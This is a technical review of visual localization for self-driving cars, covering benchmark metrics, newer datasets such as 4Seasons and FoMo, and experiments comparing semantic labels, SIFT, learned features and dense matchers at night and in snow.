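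Fixed thresholds have another weakness. If the nearest building is far away, moving the camera by 20 cm hardly changes the image, so neither the method being tested nor the reference algorithm can determine the position to that accuracy. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose a measure in pixels. They project the same 3D points into the image from the reference pose and from the estimated pose, and take the largest distance between the two projections of any point. This measure leaves more room for improvement, since the D2-Net system placed 71.7% of the v1.1 night photographs within 0.25 m and 2 degrees, but only 36.1% within 10 pixels. The pixel measure is fairer to the methods and suits applications that overlay graphics on a camera image. For a car, however, distances in metres matter more, because the width of its lane does not depend on how far away the buildings are.

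### Single images and rare large errors

Most of these scores describe a method that receives one image and no prior estimate of its position. A car has a stream of images and can roughly estimate its motion between them. Toft and colleagues measured the effect of this extra information by combining the matches from a short sequence, at most about 20 m long, from all three cameras on the Oxford car. At night, the share of images that Active Search placed within 5 m and 10 degrees rose from 4.3% to 43.1% with perfect knowledge of the motion between images, and to 22.9% when the group estimated the motion from the images themselves. More recently, Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026) found that tracking with a particle filter can prevent severe errors where different places look alike (*Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*).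 A low single-image score therefore does not mean that a car using the same features would fail to localize itself.

A high localization rate does not mean that a car would be safe, because the rate treats all failures alike. An estimate that is 6 m off counts the same as one that is 600 m off, or as no estimate at all. But a car can cope much better with a missing estimate than with a wrong one that looks reliable.

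Even a perfect score would not rule out rare errors. If a method makes no errors on *n* independent images, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For the 5,616 test images of RobotCar Seasons version 2, that upper limit is one error in 1,872 images, or about one every two minutes at 15 images per second. Ford's analysis allows the whole localization system about one undetected failure in 100 million hours. The system can catch many of the camera's errors, but no image benchmark comes close to testing for so low a failure rate.

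Engineers also can't infer the rate of large errors from the size of typical ones. Wu and Campbell (2025), in *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, compared visual position estimates with GPS positions. In poor weather and light, the errors did not follow a Gaussian distribution (bell curve), and a mixture of Gaussians fit them better.

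A single Gaussian fitted to all the position errors can greatly underestimate how often large errors occur. Suppose that 95% of the errors along the road follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 m and the other 5% follow one with a standard deviation of 5 m. The overall standard deviation is about 1.1 m. A single Gaussian of that width predicts an error of more than 5 m about once in 100,000 images, but such errors occur about once in 63.

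### Newer datasets

Several newer collections fill some of these gaps. Two of them come from cars and include both night and winter.

| | Recorded from | Conditions | Size | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Seasons | Car | All seasons, day and night | 350 km | Poses based on satellite positioning |
| Ithaca365 | Car | Sun, rain, snow and night | Repeated drives on a 15 km route | GPS |
| Oxford Day and Night | Wearable camera | Day and night | 9,998 query images | Poses from video and additional sensors |
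| FoMo | Off-road robot | All seasons, deep snow, a rainy night | 64 km | Positions from satellite receivers |

4Seasons covers far more road than the three older benchmarks. Its reference poses use satellite positioning, so an image can stay in the dataset even if none of its features match images from another season. The dataset table in *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2025) lists 4Seasons as an urban dataset without lidar or radar.

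Ithaca365 includes several drives in the same condition. Wu and Campbell used three drives each in sunshine, in snow and at night: one as a map, one to train their error model and one to test it. Each training or test drive had about 10,000 images. Researchers can use the repeated drives to check whether a result from one snowy day holds on another, which RobotCar Seasons does not allow. Wu and Campbell treated snow and night as separate conditions, so their results do not cover snowy nights.

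Oxford Day and Night has 7,179 night queries, compared with 191 in Aachen v1.1, so its night results have much less sampling error. It covers five sites with 5,466 reference images, and its loosest thresholds are 1 m and 10 degrees instead of 5 m and 10 degrees. *ImLoc* placed 97.9% of the day images within 0.25 m and 2 degrees, averaged over the sites, so the daytime benchmark is close to saturation. At night the average was 74.8%, but it ranged from 37.4% at Keble College to 87.2% at the Robotics Institute. An average over a whole city can therefore hide places where a method usually fails. The dataset is less informative about cars because it was recorded by a person on foot, who moves more slowly than a car and sees the street from the pavement.

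FoMo has the harshest winter, with snow more than 1 m deep in the open and roadside banks that often exceeded 3 m. Boxan and colleagues drove a robot along six routes in a forest north of Quebec City, on 12 occasions over a year. Three satellite receivers on the robot give its position to within centimetres on open roads and tens of centimetres under trees, but they do not give its orientation reliably. FoMo therefore has no localization rates based on distance and angle. Boxan and colleagues instead measure drift, the position error that builds up over stretches of 100 to 800 m, as a percentage of the distance travelled.

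Their results show that winter can also cause errors in lidar localization. Lidar is the sensor used to produce the reference poses in RobotCar Seasons. With a map made in January, a lidar system drifted by 46.5% on an October drive because the snowbanks in the map had disappeared. A system using a stereo camera and inertial sensors drifted by only 0.9%. It corrected its position whenever it recognized a place it had already passed, which the lidar system did not do.

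A low drift figure can also hide a failure to track the whole route. On two other drives, the camera system drifted by only 1.2% and 1.3% but tracked less than 90% of the route. On a rainy November night, it found too few matching features and lost track so early that Boxan and colleagues could not calculate its drift, while the lidar system drifted by 4.3%. No snow had fallen yet, so that drive tested the camera in darkness against a snowy map, but not on a snowy night.

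## Experiments comparing segmentation with hand-designed features

Most direct tests of object classes against local features date from 2018 to 2020, when SIFT was still the usual standard of comparison. Stenborg and colleagues ran the clearest test in 2018, because their particle filter used only class labels from the images. They made a map from a drive through Pittsburgh on 1 September 2010 and used it to locate the car on 11 drives over the following year. The route ran about nine kilometres through city streets, suburbs and parks.

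The rival system matched SIFT features to the map and tracked the car with a Kalman filter, which keeps one best estimate and its uncertainty instead of many candidate poses. Both systems received the same motion data. The group measured how often the error stayed within 0.5, 1 and 2 m on each drive, and overall the two systems did about equally well. The label-based filter was within 1 m most of the time. That is not accurate enough to keep a lane, since the sideways error on local streets must stay within 0.29 m, according to Ford's analysis.

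Stenborg and colleagues acknowledged that their results did not strongly support the claim that semantic labels are more robust than hand-designed features over the long term. If an object's class is more stable than its appearance, the label-based filter should have outperformed the feature-based one as the seasons changed. The labels' clear advantage was that they gave similar accuracy with a much smaller map.

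The label-based filter failed at mislabelled roadsides and along uniform walls and forests. The SIFT system failed when too few matches survived RANSAC, which happened mostly in the parks, where vegetation filled the image and changed with the seasons. During these failures it relied on the measured motion alone, and its error grew until enough matches returned.

The motion data made the task easier than it would be in a real car. The group computed the motion from the true poses and then added noise. The rotation rate also had a slowly changing error, but the speed had only random noise, with a variance of 0.0004. If the unit is metres per second and each of the 15 readings per second has its own noise, the estimated position of a car at 50 km/h drifts by only about 1.4 cm along the road in 100 m. A real speed sensor that reads 1% too high would cause an error of 1 m over the same distance.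 Both systems benefited, but accurate speed is especially useful to a filter that cannot measure how far along a wall the car is.

### Adding labels to feature matching

Because labels and SIFT failed in different places, several groups combined them. The simplest way is to discard any match whose labels disagree, for example when a map point on a building matches a pixel that the segmenter labels as vegetation. This raises the share of correct matches, so RANSAC needs fewer attempts. But it checks each match using the label of a single pixel, and it cannot help if the image has too few correct matches.

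Images often have too few correct feature matches for localization. In one part of the Pittsburgh benchmark, Toft and colleagues found fewer than 7 correct matches in about 70% of the images, whereas feature-based systems typically need 12 or more to compute and check a pose. Their method, semantic match consistency, therefore checks the camera positions that each SIFT match allows against the whole labelled map, including the many points SIFT failed to match.

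Whole-map scoring worked much better than discarding matches one by one. In the Pittsburgh suburbs, it placed 44.6% of images within 0.25 m and 2 degrees, compared with 24.6% for the one-by-one filter. At night in Oxford, it placed 45.4% within 5 m and 10 degrees, compared with 16.7%. By day in Oxford, the two methods were practically equal at the tightest threshold, at 50.6% and 50.7%, because ordinary matching already supplied enough correct matches.

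However, some of the improvement over plain SIFT may come from using the direction of gravity. The software needs this direction to limit the camera positions for each match, and Toft and colleagues took it from the true poses. It also makes ordinary pose estimation easier, because a pose can then be computed from two matches instead of three. If 3% of the matches are correct, RANSAC needs about 1,100 attempts on average to draw two correct ones and about 37,000 to draw three, and the software made 10,000.

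At night in Oxford, plain SIFT with three matches placed 16.0% of the images within 5 m, and adding segmentation labels raised this to 45.4%. Using the direction of gravity and two matches reached 46.8% without labels and 63.1% with them. In urban Pittsburgh, labels added 33 percentage points at the tightest threshold with three matches, but only 9 points with two. Labels therefore help in both cases, but the comparison is fairer when the methods with and without labels both use the direction of gravity.

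A rough position also improves localization without labels. In the version 2 results in Toft and colleagues' later journal article, Active Search with a rough position located 11.1% of the dry-night images within 0.25 m, about the same as semantic match consistency (10.2%). Within 5 m, Active Search located 12.4% without the rough position and 35.0% with it, while semantic match consistency was clearly better at 50.9%. A car usually has a rough position from its satellite receiver or its previous estimate, so labels probably help less in actual driving than a comparison with unaided SIFT suggests.

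### Ranking retrieved photographs by their labels

Labels can also help to choose which stored photographs to trust. In *Visual Localization Using Sparse Semantic 3D Map*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2019) first retrieved 30 candidate photographs for each daytime query and 50 for each night-time query. The software matched SIFT features between the query and each candidate and computed a temporary pose from each set of matches. Using each pose, it projected the labelled map into the query image and counted the points that landed on pixels of their own class. This count became the weight of every match from that candidate in a final round of RANSAC. The method doesn't need the direction of gravity or the height of the camera.

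On the dry night in Oxford, this ranking increased the share of images located within 5 m from 1.8% to 41.3%. The share located within 0.25 m rose from 34.4% to 61.1% in snow and from 13.2% to 50.7% in sunshine.

These increases exaggerate the value of the labels, because the version without labels was weak. It pooled the matches from all the candidates and gave equal weight to those from photographs of the wrong place. At the tightest threshold it did worse than Active Search in all nine conditions. On the dry night, adopting the pose of the most similar stored photograph would have placed 15.5% of the images within 5 m. Shi and colleagues did not test a ranking without labels, such as by how many SIFT matches agree with each temporary pose. The experiment therefore shows that ranking the candidates helps, but not how much of the gain requires labels.

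The table below gives the Oxford night results for each method with and without labels. The figures are the percentages of images localized within 0.25 m, 0.5 m and 5 m, with the usual angle limits. The first row comes from Larsson and colleagues, who reran the simple filter with a newer segmenter. The test sets differ between rows, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Use of the labels | Without labels | With labels |
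|---|---|---|
| Discard matches whose labels disagree (19 classes) | 3.7 / 10.7 / 23.3 | 8.2 / 21.2 / 35.7 |
| Score matches by the whole map, three matches per pose | 0.5 / 4.2 / 16.0 | 7.6 / 21.5 / 45.4 |
| Score matches by the whole map, two matches and gravity | 5.1 / 20.8 / 46.8 | 13.0 / 34.1 / 63.1 |
| Rank retrieved photographs (dry night only) | 0.0 / 0.0 / 1.8 | 9.1 / 21.2 / 41.3 |

Labels improved every system in the table. But the systems without labels also all used SIFT, and their results within 5 m ranged from 1.8% to 46.8%, so the rest of the pipeline can matter as much as the labels.

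Toft and colleagues also added 69 daytime and 13 night images from the Oxford collection to their segmenter's training data and labelled them by hand, and Shi and colleagues added 20 night images of Oxford to theirs. This is little work compared with labelling a whole dataset, but it means that neither experiment tested a segmenter at night in a city missing from its training data. For Pittsburgh, Toft and colleagues used a segmenter trained only on Cityscapes, and whole-map scoring still helped in every type of area. The labels were therefore useful across seasonal changes without local training images, although such images might have improved the results further.

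A later experiment found that semantic labels gave almost no benefit at night. *Dense Semantic 3D Map Based Long-Term Visual Localization with Hybrid Features* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2020) ranked candidates in the same way but used a denser map and matched learned R2D2 features as well as SIFT. On the original Aachen night photographs, labels raised the scores at the three thresholds from 42.9%, 66.3% and 86.7% to 44.9%, 67.3% and 87.8%. Out of 98 photographs, that is two more localized at the first threshold and one more at each of the others. By day, the labels added almost 9 percentage points at the tightest threshold. The gain at night may have been small because R2D2 already supplied many of the correct matches that SIFT misses in the dark.

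### Combining labels with three-dimensional shape

Another approach builds the labels into the descriptor itself. In *Semantic Visual Localization*, Schönberger, Pollefeys and colleagues (2017) divided the scene into cubes with 30 cm sides and marked each as empty, unobserved or occupied by a certain class. They then trained a network to fill in the missing parts of blocks about 10 m across. To do this, the network first had to compress the visible part of each block into 256 numbers that captured its shape and classes, and these numbers served as the block's descriptor. The software matched blocks between the query and the map, aligned the two, and counted how many occupied cubes agreed in position and class.

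The method was most useful when the viewpoint changed. One test on KITTI, a collection of driving data from Germany, matched queries to a map at 57 places where the car crossed its earlier path at about a right angle. SIFT located none of the queries. The new descriptor located many of them, and a version without class labels did much worse. When the car returned in the same direction, the two versions performed about equally well.

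To test seasonal change, the group used recordings a robot made on a university campus over 15 months, with and without leaves and snow. The method did better than all the other methods tested, including SIFT, in every combination of drives. Even the version without labels beat the existing methods by a wide margin, so shape accounts for a good part of the result.

Using shape also gave the method an advantage over SIFT. Schönberger and colleagues took the distances for the campus test from lidar, which does not depend on daylight. A car with only cameras would have to estimate distances from images, which darkness and blur degrade. Toft and colleagues point out that the campus collection contains no images taken at night or in rain, so the test could not measure how the method performs in those conditions.

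Repeated structures caused errors of tens of metres. More rarely, two similar places caused an error of hundreds of metres. Combining five consecutive images greatly reduced both kinds of error. The segmenter was trained only on daytime images without snow, and the group expected training for other conditions to improve the results.

### Learning finer classes

Human-defined classes are too broad to expose many false matches. If SIFT confuses the windows of two houses, both carry the label "building" and the filter keeps the false match. Larsson and colleagues therefore replaced the 19 classes with a larger set derived from the network's own features. For each pixel, the network computes a list of numbers called a feature vector. The standard *k*-means algorithm groups a sample of these vectors into *k* clusters so that each vector lies close to the centre of its cluster. The cluster numbers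 then serve as the labels that the network is trained to predict.

The group chose the number of clusters, *k*, freely because nobody had to name or draw the classes. One hundred equally common clusters would convey up to 6.6 bits per label, compared with 3.5 bits for the 11 stationary Cityscapes classes. The network split common classes such as road, building and vegetation into several clusters each.

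Clustering alone does not ensure that a wall falls into the same cluster by day and at night. The group therefore also trained the network on correspondences, pairs of pixels that show the same physical point in different conditions, and penalized it when the two pixels received different labels. The images for these pairs came from the same drives as the test images but from different stretches of road.

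To compare the labels, the group used the simple filter that discards mismatched SIFT matches. The results for Oxford at night were as follows:

| Labels used to filter matches | Within 0.25 m | Within 0.5 m | Within 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 3.7% | 10.7% | 23.3% |
| 19 human classes | 8.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| 20 clusters | 1.9% | 6.5% | 18.9% |
| 100 clusters | 8.9% | 25.4% | 40.6% |
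| 100 clusters, computed only once | 11.0% | 28.4% | 45.2% |
| 200 clusters | 9.6% | 25.9% | 44.1% |
| 1,000 clusters | 6.5% | 17.9% | 35.7% |

The best network did not recompute its clusters during training, which Larsson and colleagues suggest helped it retain what it had learned earlier from human labels. With 20 clusters, the filter did worse than no filter, so it must have removed correct matches as well as false ones. Learned classes are therefore not inherently better than human-defined ones.

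The experiments appear to use the RobotCar Seasons version 2 test set, whose night images come from 429 places. If each place counts as one observation, a score near 36% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The best network beats the human-defined classes by 9.5 points within 5 m, which is probably too large a lead to be chance. Its lead of 2.8 points within 0.25 m is less certain.

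The scores rise and then fall because RANSAC needs both a high share of correct matches and enough of them. Suppose, for example, that an image has 1,000 matches, of which 30 are correct, and RANSAC makes 10,000 draws of three matches each.

| Invented filter | Correct matches left | False matches left | Share correct | Chance of drawing three correct matches at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
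| None | 30 | 970 | 3% | 22% |
| Few classes | 29 | 485 | 6% | 80% |
| 100 clusters | 24 | 97 | 20% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 clusters | 6 | 19 | 24% | Over 99.9% |

With 1,000 clusters, the share of correct matches is highest, but six correct matches are too few to reliably distinguish the true pose from one that fits several false matches by chance. Very fine clusters separate pixels that belong together, so a small change in light can move a window frame into a neighbouring cluster. Larsson and colleagues also found that the network with 1,000 clusters left a high share of correct matches but few in total.

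In Oxford by day, the filter with the best network placed 61.6% of the images within 0.25 m, only slightly more than the 58.4% placed without a filter. In the Pittsburgh parks, the same filter raised the share from 27.3% to 51.4%, whereas the 19 human-defined classes reached only 35.0%. This fits the explanation that broad classes are least useful where one class, here vegetation, fills the image.

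### What the training contributed

The correspondences accounted for much of the clusters' advantage at night. With 200 clusters, the network placed 44.1% of the night images within 5 m. A network trained without the penalty for disagreement between conditions, but with clusters still computed from Oxford images, placed 34.0%. A network that learned its 200 clusters only from Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas placed 26.8%, slightly more than plain SIFT.

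For the 19 human classes, training with correspondences and some labelled Oxford images made no difference at night, when the score within 5 m was 35.7% with or without it. This is surprising because Larsson and colleagues had found in their earlier paper that such training clearly improved the labels on Oxford's night images. One possible explanation is that the labels improved in areas where SIFT finds few correct matches. In the example images, the network labelled the road correctly at night after this training, but Schönberger and colleagues observed that SIFT's successful matches across conditions lay mostly on buildings. A higher mIoU therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better localization.

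The clusters also worked better when the network had first learned to distinguish human classes such as roads, buildings and trees, even though the clusters themselves did not need names. Larsson and colleagues normally started from a network trained for semantic segmentation. When they started from one trained only to classify whole images, the 200-cluster score within 5 m fell from 44.1% to 36.4%.

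### A failure in another city

A car maker would want to train a segmenter once and use it in many cities. Larsson and colleagues tested this by training networks with correspondences from Pittsburgh and evaluating them in Oxford, and vice versa.

The 19-class network trained with correspondences from Pittsburgh failed almost completely in Oxford. At night it placed 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.2% of the images within the three thresholds, far below the results without labels. By day it placed 20.7% of the images within 5 m, instead of 97.1%. A 19-class network trained with correspondences from Oxford did much better in urban Pittsburgh, where it placed 69.7% of the images within 0.25 m. This was less than with local training (75.4%) but more than without labels (65.3%).

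The cause is not established. The Pittsburgh data contain no night images, which might explain a poor result at night but not the failure by day. Larsson and colleagues had recognised that the network can satisfy the correspondences in training by giving every pixel in the new images the same class, so they added 66 labelled Pittsburgh images to one training set and 40 labelled Oxford images to the other. But if every pixel in Oxford had received the same class, no labels would have disagreed, and the filter would have kept every match and given the same result as plain SIFT. The labels on the map must instead have differed from those on the query images for most of the correct matches. The training or a mistake in running the test could have caused this.

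The networks with 200 clusters did not fail in this way. One of them, trained with correspondences from Pittsburgh, placed 99.8% of Oxford's daytime images within 5 m, but only 24.2% of its night images. This was about the same as with no filter (23.3%), so the finer classes no longer helped at night.

The most reliable choices for a new city in these experiments were two networks trained only on human labels. One learned the 66 classes of Mapillary Vistas, and the other learned the 19 Cityscapes classes from both Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas. Neither was trained on images from the test collections, yet they localized 36.6% and 35.7% of Oxford's night images to within 5 m. In urban Pittsburgh, the 66-class network localized 75.4% of the images to within 0.25 m, compared with 71.8% for the 19-class network. Mapillary Vistas covers many places, seasons and kinds of weather, and this variety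 may have been more useful than correspondences from one other city.

### Near-perfect scores with a particle filter

The label-based particle filter with the finer classes achieved the highest scores. Two papers report different figures for this filter on Extended CMU Seasons. The table gives the percentages of images within the tightest and loosest thresholds.

| Area and labels | Within 0.25 m, 2019 paper | Within 0.25 m, later article | Within 5 m, 2019 paper | Within 5 m, later article |
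|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban, 19 classes | 84.7% | 88.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Urban, 200 clusters | 95.3% | 94.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Suburban, 19 classes | 76.6% | 97.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Suburban, 200 clusters | 87.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Park, 19 classes | 39.0% | 81.8% | 95.6% | 99.9% |
| Park, 200 clusters | 64.8% | 97.6% | 89.3% | 99.9% |

The 2019 figures are from Larsson and colleagues and the later ones from Toft and colleagues. The two papers' urban results are similar, but the share of park images that the 200-cluster filter placed within 0.25 m rose from 64.8% to 97.6%, for unclear reasons. In both papers, the finer classes improved accuracy at the tightest threshold. In the 2019 park results, however, the 200-cluster filter placed fewer images within 5 m than the 19-class one, so it was more precise when it worked but failed more often.

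Toft and colleagues took the results as a sign that long-term localization can be solved robustly for robots that continuously receive images and motion data. But as in the 2018 experiment, the motion data came from adding noise to the reference poses. Any error in the reference poses therefore also entered the motion data, which makes it easier for the filter to reproduce those poses to within 0.25 m.

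Most rival methods in the tables located each image separately, while the filter used all the images up to that point. The tables don't include a SIFT-based filter with the same motion data. When Stenborg and colleagues compared such a filter with one using the original segmentation labels, the two performed about equally well, so some of the lead over single-image methods must come from tracking. The 200-cluster network was also trained on other stretches of the same route, recorded on the same drives. Its performance in Oxford after training in Pittsburgh suggests it might lose some of its advantage elsewhere.

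The scores also include no night images, because the Pittsburgh collection has none. Toft and colleagues did not run the filter on the Oxford images because it takes a couple of seconds to settle on a position, and the Oxford sequences are too short.

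## Experiments with learned features

Most of the experiments in which class labels improved localization compared them with SIFT. Learned features have since surpassed SIFT, and like segmenters they come from networks trained on many images. A harder test is therefore whether labels add anything to the features such a network already extracts.

### How a network learns to find and describe points

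People can label the road in an image by hand, but they can't tell which of a million pixels make the best features, so developers need another source of training targets.

As Toft and colleagues describe, the developers of SuperPoint, a widely used learned feature, first trained a detector on synthetic images. They then ran it on several warped copies of each real photograph, mapped the detections back to the original, and used them as targets for the final network. This network has a shared first part and separate outputs for detection scores and descriptors. The method needs no human labels, but warping a daytime photograph doesn't show the network how the scene looks at night. Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert (2025), in *RIPE*, point out that such artificial changes poorly reproduce the long-term changes of real scenes.

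D2-Net uses a single output to both detect and describe feature points. It turns the image into a stack of feature maps, and the values at one position across all the maps form the descriptor. A position becomes a feature point if its value in one of the maps is a local maximum. D2-Net was trained on MegaDepth, a collection of tourist photographs with 3D models that show which pixels in different photographs correspond. The image pairs contain real changes in lighting, but Künzel and colleagues note that the 3D models rely on SIFT. Pairs that SIFT could not match, such as many day-night pairs, are therefore likely to be scarce in the training data.

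### Matching points in context

Nearest-neighbour matching compares descriptors one at a time, so it cannot distinguish two identical windows. SuperGlue, a learned matcher, first updates each point's descriptor with information about the other points in both images, so a window beside a drainpipe gets a different descriptor from an identical window beside a door. LightGlue is a faster successor that stops early on easy image pairs.

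*SFD2* (Xue, Budvytis and Cipolla, 2023) lists results for SuperPoint features matched by nearest neighbour and by SuperGlue, which show the effect of the matcher. On the dry night images in the original RobotCar Seasons test set, nearest-neighbour matching placed 16.9%, 41.6% and 71.5% of the images within 0.25 m, 0.5 m and 5 m. SuperGlue raised these figures to 24.2%, 62.6% and 87.4%.

The Pittsburgh results allow a comparison with methods that use labels. They also include a category for snow, which Toft and colleagues' tables omit. The second row below is Shi and colleagues' method, which ranks retrieved photographs by their labels. The last row is Xue and colleagues' own feature, which they trained with class labels.

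| Images within 0.25 m and 2 degrees | Parks | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 20.0% | 46.1% |
| SIFT, photographs ranked by labels | 63.6% | 84.1% |
| SuperPoint, nearest neighbour | 57.4% | 80.7% |
| SuperPoint with SuperGlue | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| SFD2, nearest neighbour | 86.4% | 92.9% |

SIFT with labels did better than SuperPoint with simple matching, but SuperPoint with SuperGlue did much better than either. SuperGlue's use of context probably gives some of the benefit that labels gave SIFT, because both help to reject matches that look right locally but do not fit their surroundings. The cluster-based particle filter still scored higher in the parks (97.6%), although it also used motion data derived from the true poses.

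Matching with SuperGlue takes time because it relates every point to every other point. According to Xue and colleagues, it takes 52 ms for a pair of images with 2,000 points each and 147 ms with 4,000. Matching a query to 20 retrieved photographs one after another would therefore take about one to three seconds.

### Dense matching and the turning point at night

A matcher can't match a point that the detector missed. Toft and colleagues tested how often this limits localization by giving SIFT suitable reference photographs for each night image in Aachen. SIFT still failed to place 28% of the images within 5 m. When the group took learned descriptors from a regular grid, without a detector, the failures fell to 15%. The test changed both the descriptor and the detector, so the improvement comes from both.

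Asymmetric hypercolumn matching, which Germain, Bourmaud and Lepetit published in 2019, uses no feature detector on the query image. A hypercolumn joins the values that several layers of a network compute for the same image position, so it covers both fine edges and larger structures. The software retrieves similar map photographs, selects feature points in them with SuperPoint, and compares each point's hypercolumn with those at all positions in the query image. It can therefore match a point that a detector would miss at night, provided the night image contains the pattern.

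This made a large difference on the Oxford car's blurred night images. The table gives Toft and colleagues' results for the dry night in RobotCar Seasons version 2.

| Method | Within 0.25 m | Within 0.5 m | Within 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Search (SIFT) | 2.7% | 7.1% | 12.4% |
| Semantic match consistency (SIFT and labels) | 10.2% | 26.5% | 50.9% |
| Retrieval and SuperPoint | 13.3% | 24.8% | 41.2% |
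| Retrieval and D2-Net | 27.0% | 48.7% | 59.7% |
| Retrieval and hypercolumn matching | 20.8% | 67.7% | 96.9% |

Hypercolumn matching beat the label-based method by 46 percentage points within 5 m, far more than sampling error could explain for this one night. On the rainy night, it led by 51 points. SuperPoint did worse than SIFT with labels at the loosest threshold, so learned features alone were not enough to replace labels. The improvement probably came mainly from no longer relying on a detector in blurred images, and Toft and colleagues give the same explanation.

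Results from other conditions support this explanation. On Aachen's sharp night photographs, hypercolumn matching placed 78.6% of the images within 5 m, compared with 85.7% for D2-Net with retrieval. By day in Oxford, it was often less precise than the label-based method. At dawn, for example, it placed 48.9% of the images within 0.25 m, while the label-based method placed 56.4%.

The comparison does not isolate the value of segmentation, because the two systems also differ in their features and use of retrieval. A direct test would add labels to hypercolumn matching, but the published table contains no such system.

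### Dense matching with RoMa

RoMa, a newer network, estimates where each pixel of one image appears in another and how reliable each match is. To build its map, *ImLoc* uses RoMa to match photographs with known poses, then triangulates a depth for each pixel and stores the depths with the photograph. To locate a query image on the road, it uses RoMa again to match the query to the retrieved map photographs, looks up the depth of each matched pixel and passes the resulting 3D points to PnP and RANSAC.

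In one *ImLoc* experiment, restricting RoMa's matches to points selected by SuperPoint reduced accuracy. The test used phone images taken in and around three sites and a strict threshold of 0.1 m and 1 degree. Using all the matches raised the localization rate from 52.8% to 58.8% at one site, from 69.5% to 73.7% at another and from 88.8% to 90.1% at the third.

Dense matching helps much more at night than by day. *ImLoc* also reports results on Oxford Day and Night for HLoc, a standard implementation of two-stage localization. By day, HLoc placed 95.4% of the images within 0.25 m with LightGlue and ALIKED, a learned feature from 2023, and 93.8% with the dense matcher RoMa. At night, it placed 57.6% with ALIKED and LightGlue and 70.6% with RoMa.

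This method would need to run faster in a car. On a powerful graphics card, RoMa takes about 80 ms per pair of images, retrieval 50 ms and the pose calculation 200 ms. *ImLoc* retrieves 10 photographs per query for Aachen, so the total is about 1.05 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 m in that time. Until the result arrives, the car would have to estimate its position from its measured motion.

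### Current scores

The table compares night results on the two newer test sets, as percentages within 0.25 m, 0.5 m and a loosest threshold of 5 m for Aachen and 1 m for Oxford. The Aachen results for SIFT, DeDoDe (another learned feature) and ALIKED come from Künzel and colleagues, the SFD2 result from Xue and colleagues, and the rest from *ImLoc*.

| Method | Aachen v1.1, night | Oxford Day and Night, night |
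|---|---|---|
| SIFT | 30.9 / 38.2 / 46.1 | – |
| DeDoDe | 47.1 / 56.5 / 64.4 | – |
| ALIKED | 73.3 / 88.0 / 96.9 | – |
| SuperPoint with LightGlue | 70.2 / 87.4 / 97.4 | 49.6 / 57.1 / 61.7 |
| ALIKED with LightGlue | – | 57.6 / 65.5 / 69.8 |
| *ImLoc* with RoMa | 74.3 / 91.6 / 99.0 | 74.8 / 80.5 / 83.1 |
| SFD2 (2023) | 78.0 / 92.1 / 99.5 | – |

On Aachen, SFD2 (2023) localized seven more photographs than *ImLoc* (2026) at the tightest threshold and one more at each of the others. This is weak evidence for learning from labels, because SFD2 was also trained on Aachen's reference images and matched each query to 50 retrieved photographs instead of 10. Scores for the same feature also vary between papers. SIFT placed 27.2% of these night photographs within 5 m in Xue and colleagues' comparison and 46.1% in Künzel and colleagues'.

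The original Aachen set no longer separates the best features. *From Pairs to Sequences* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports night scores of 85.7%, 92.9% and 100.0% for its feature, TraqPoint. These scores match counts out of 98 photographs, so they belong to the original set and are not comparable with the table. RDD, a feature from 2025, reached 86.7%, 92.9% and 99.0%, which puts it one photograph ahead of TraqPoint on the first score and one behind on the third.

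TraqPoint's ability to track points across several images may matter more to a moving car. Most learned features are trained on pairs of images, but Liu and colleagues trained theirs on sequences of five and favoured points that stay distinctive throughout. On three drives from KITTI, TraqPoint tracked a point through 6.6 images on average, compared with 4.3 for a version trained on pairs with the same rewards.

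None of these three recent papers reports results on the RobotCar night images. Their night scores all come from hand-held or wearable cameras, not from a moving car. In Xue and colleagues' comparison on the original test set, SFD2 placed the most dry-night images within 0.25 m (27.6%), and hypercolumn matching placed the most within 5 m (93.6%).

For winter, Künzel and colleagues tested features on Boreas, a collection of repeated drives along one route. They built the map from a drive in May and tested localization on about 3,000 images from each of four other drives. In heavy snow, ALIKED placed 72.4% of the images within 25 cm, compared with 37.6% for SIFT. ALIKED reached 95.1% in rain, 91.5% in late autumn and 89.6% on a drive that the paper calls "dark". The name of that recording gives a start time of 13:58, so it shows a gloomy November afternoon, not night.

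Whole-image descriptors can also support accurate tracking without class labels or local features. Quemada-Torres and colleagues used them in a particle filter to choose map photographs, from which a second network estimated the camera's pose. They used the datasets' own motion data instead of simulated motion. The median position error was 0.17 m on 4Seasons and 0.41 m on RobotCar, where a tenth of the errors exceeded about 1 m. The RobotCar test drives took place in sun, rain and overcast weather but not at night.

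### Adding night images to the training

Differences in training data probably explain part of the performance gap between learned features. DeDoDe learned only from MegaDepth, and its night score on Aachen was closer to SIFT's than to ALIKED's. ALIKED's training data also included images from Aachen, which Künzel and colleagues consider an important reason for its lead. Several methods with high Aachen scores learned from daytime photographs of the town, so their scores may overstate how well they would work in a new city.

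Künzel and colleagues measured the effect of night images more directly. Their feature, RIPE, is trained on pairs of photographs labelled only as showing the same scene or different scenes. The network receives a reward for each match that fits a single camera movement between the two views, and a penalty if the photographs show different scenes. It can therefore learn from day-night pairs without a 3D model of the scene.

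The group replaced 20% of the training data with photographs from Tokyo 24/7, which shows 125 places by day, at dusk and at night. On Aachen at night, the score at the tightest threshold rose from 52.9% to 60.2%, a gain of 14 photographs out of 191. At the two looser thresholds, the scores rose from 67.5% to 72.8% and from 79.1% to 83.8%. The daytime scores hardly changed.

More night images did not always help. With 60% of the training data from Tokyo, the score within 0.25 m fell to 54.5% at night and from 81.6% to 71.8% by day. Künzel and colleagues suggest that the Tokyo pairs differ mainly in lighting, so the network learned less about changes in viewpoint. They compared different proportions of Tokyo data on the Aachen test itself, so the best proportion's score may be slightly too high.

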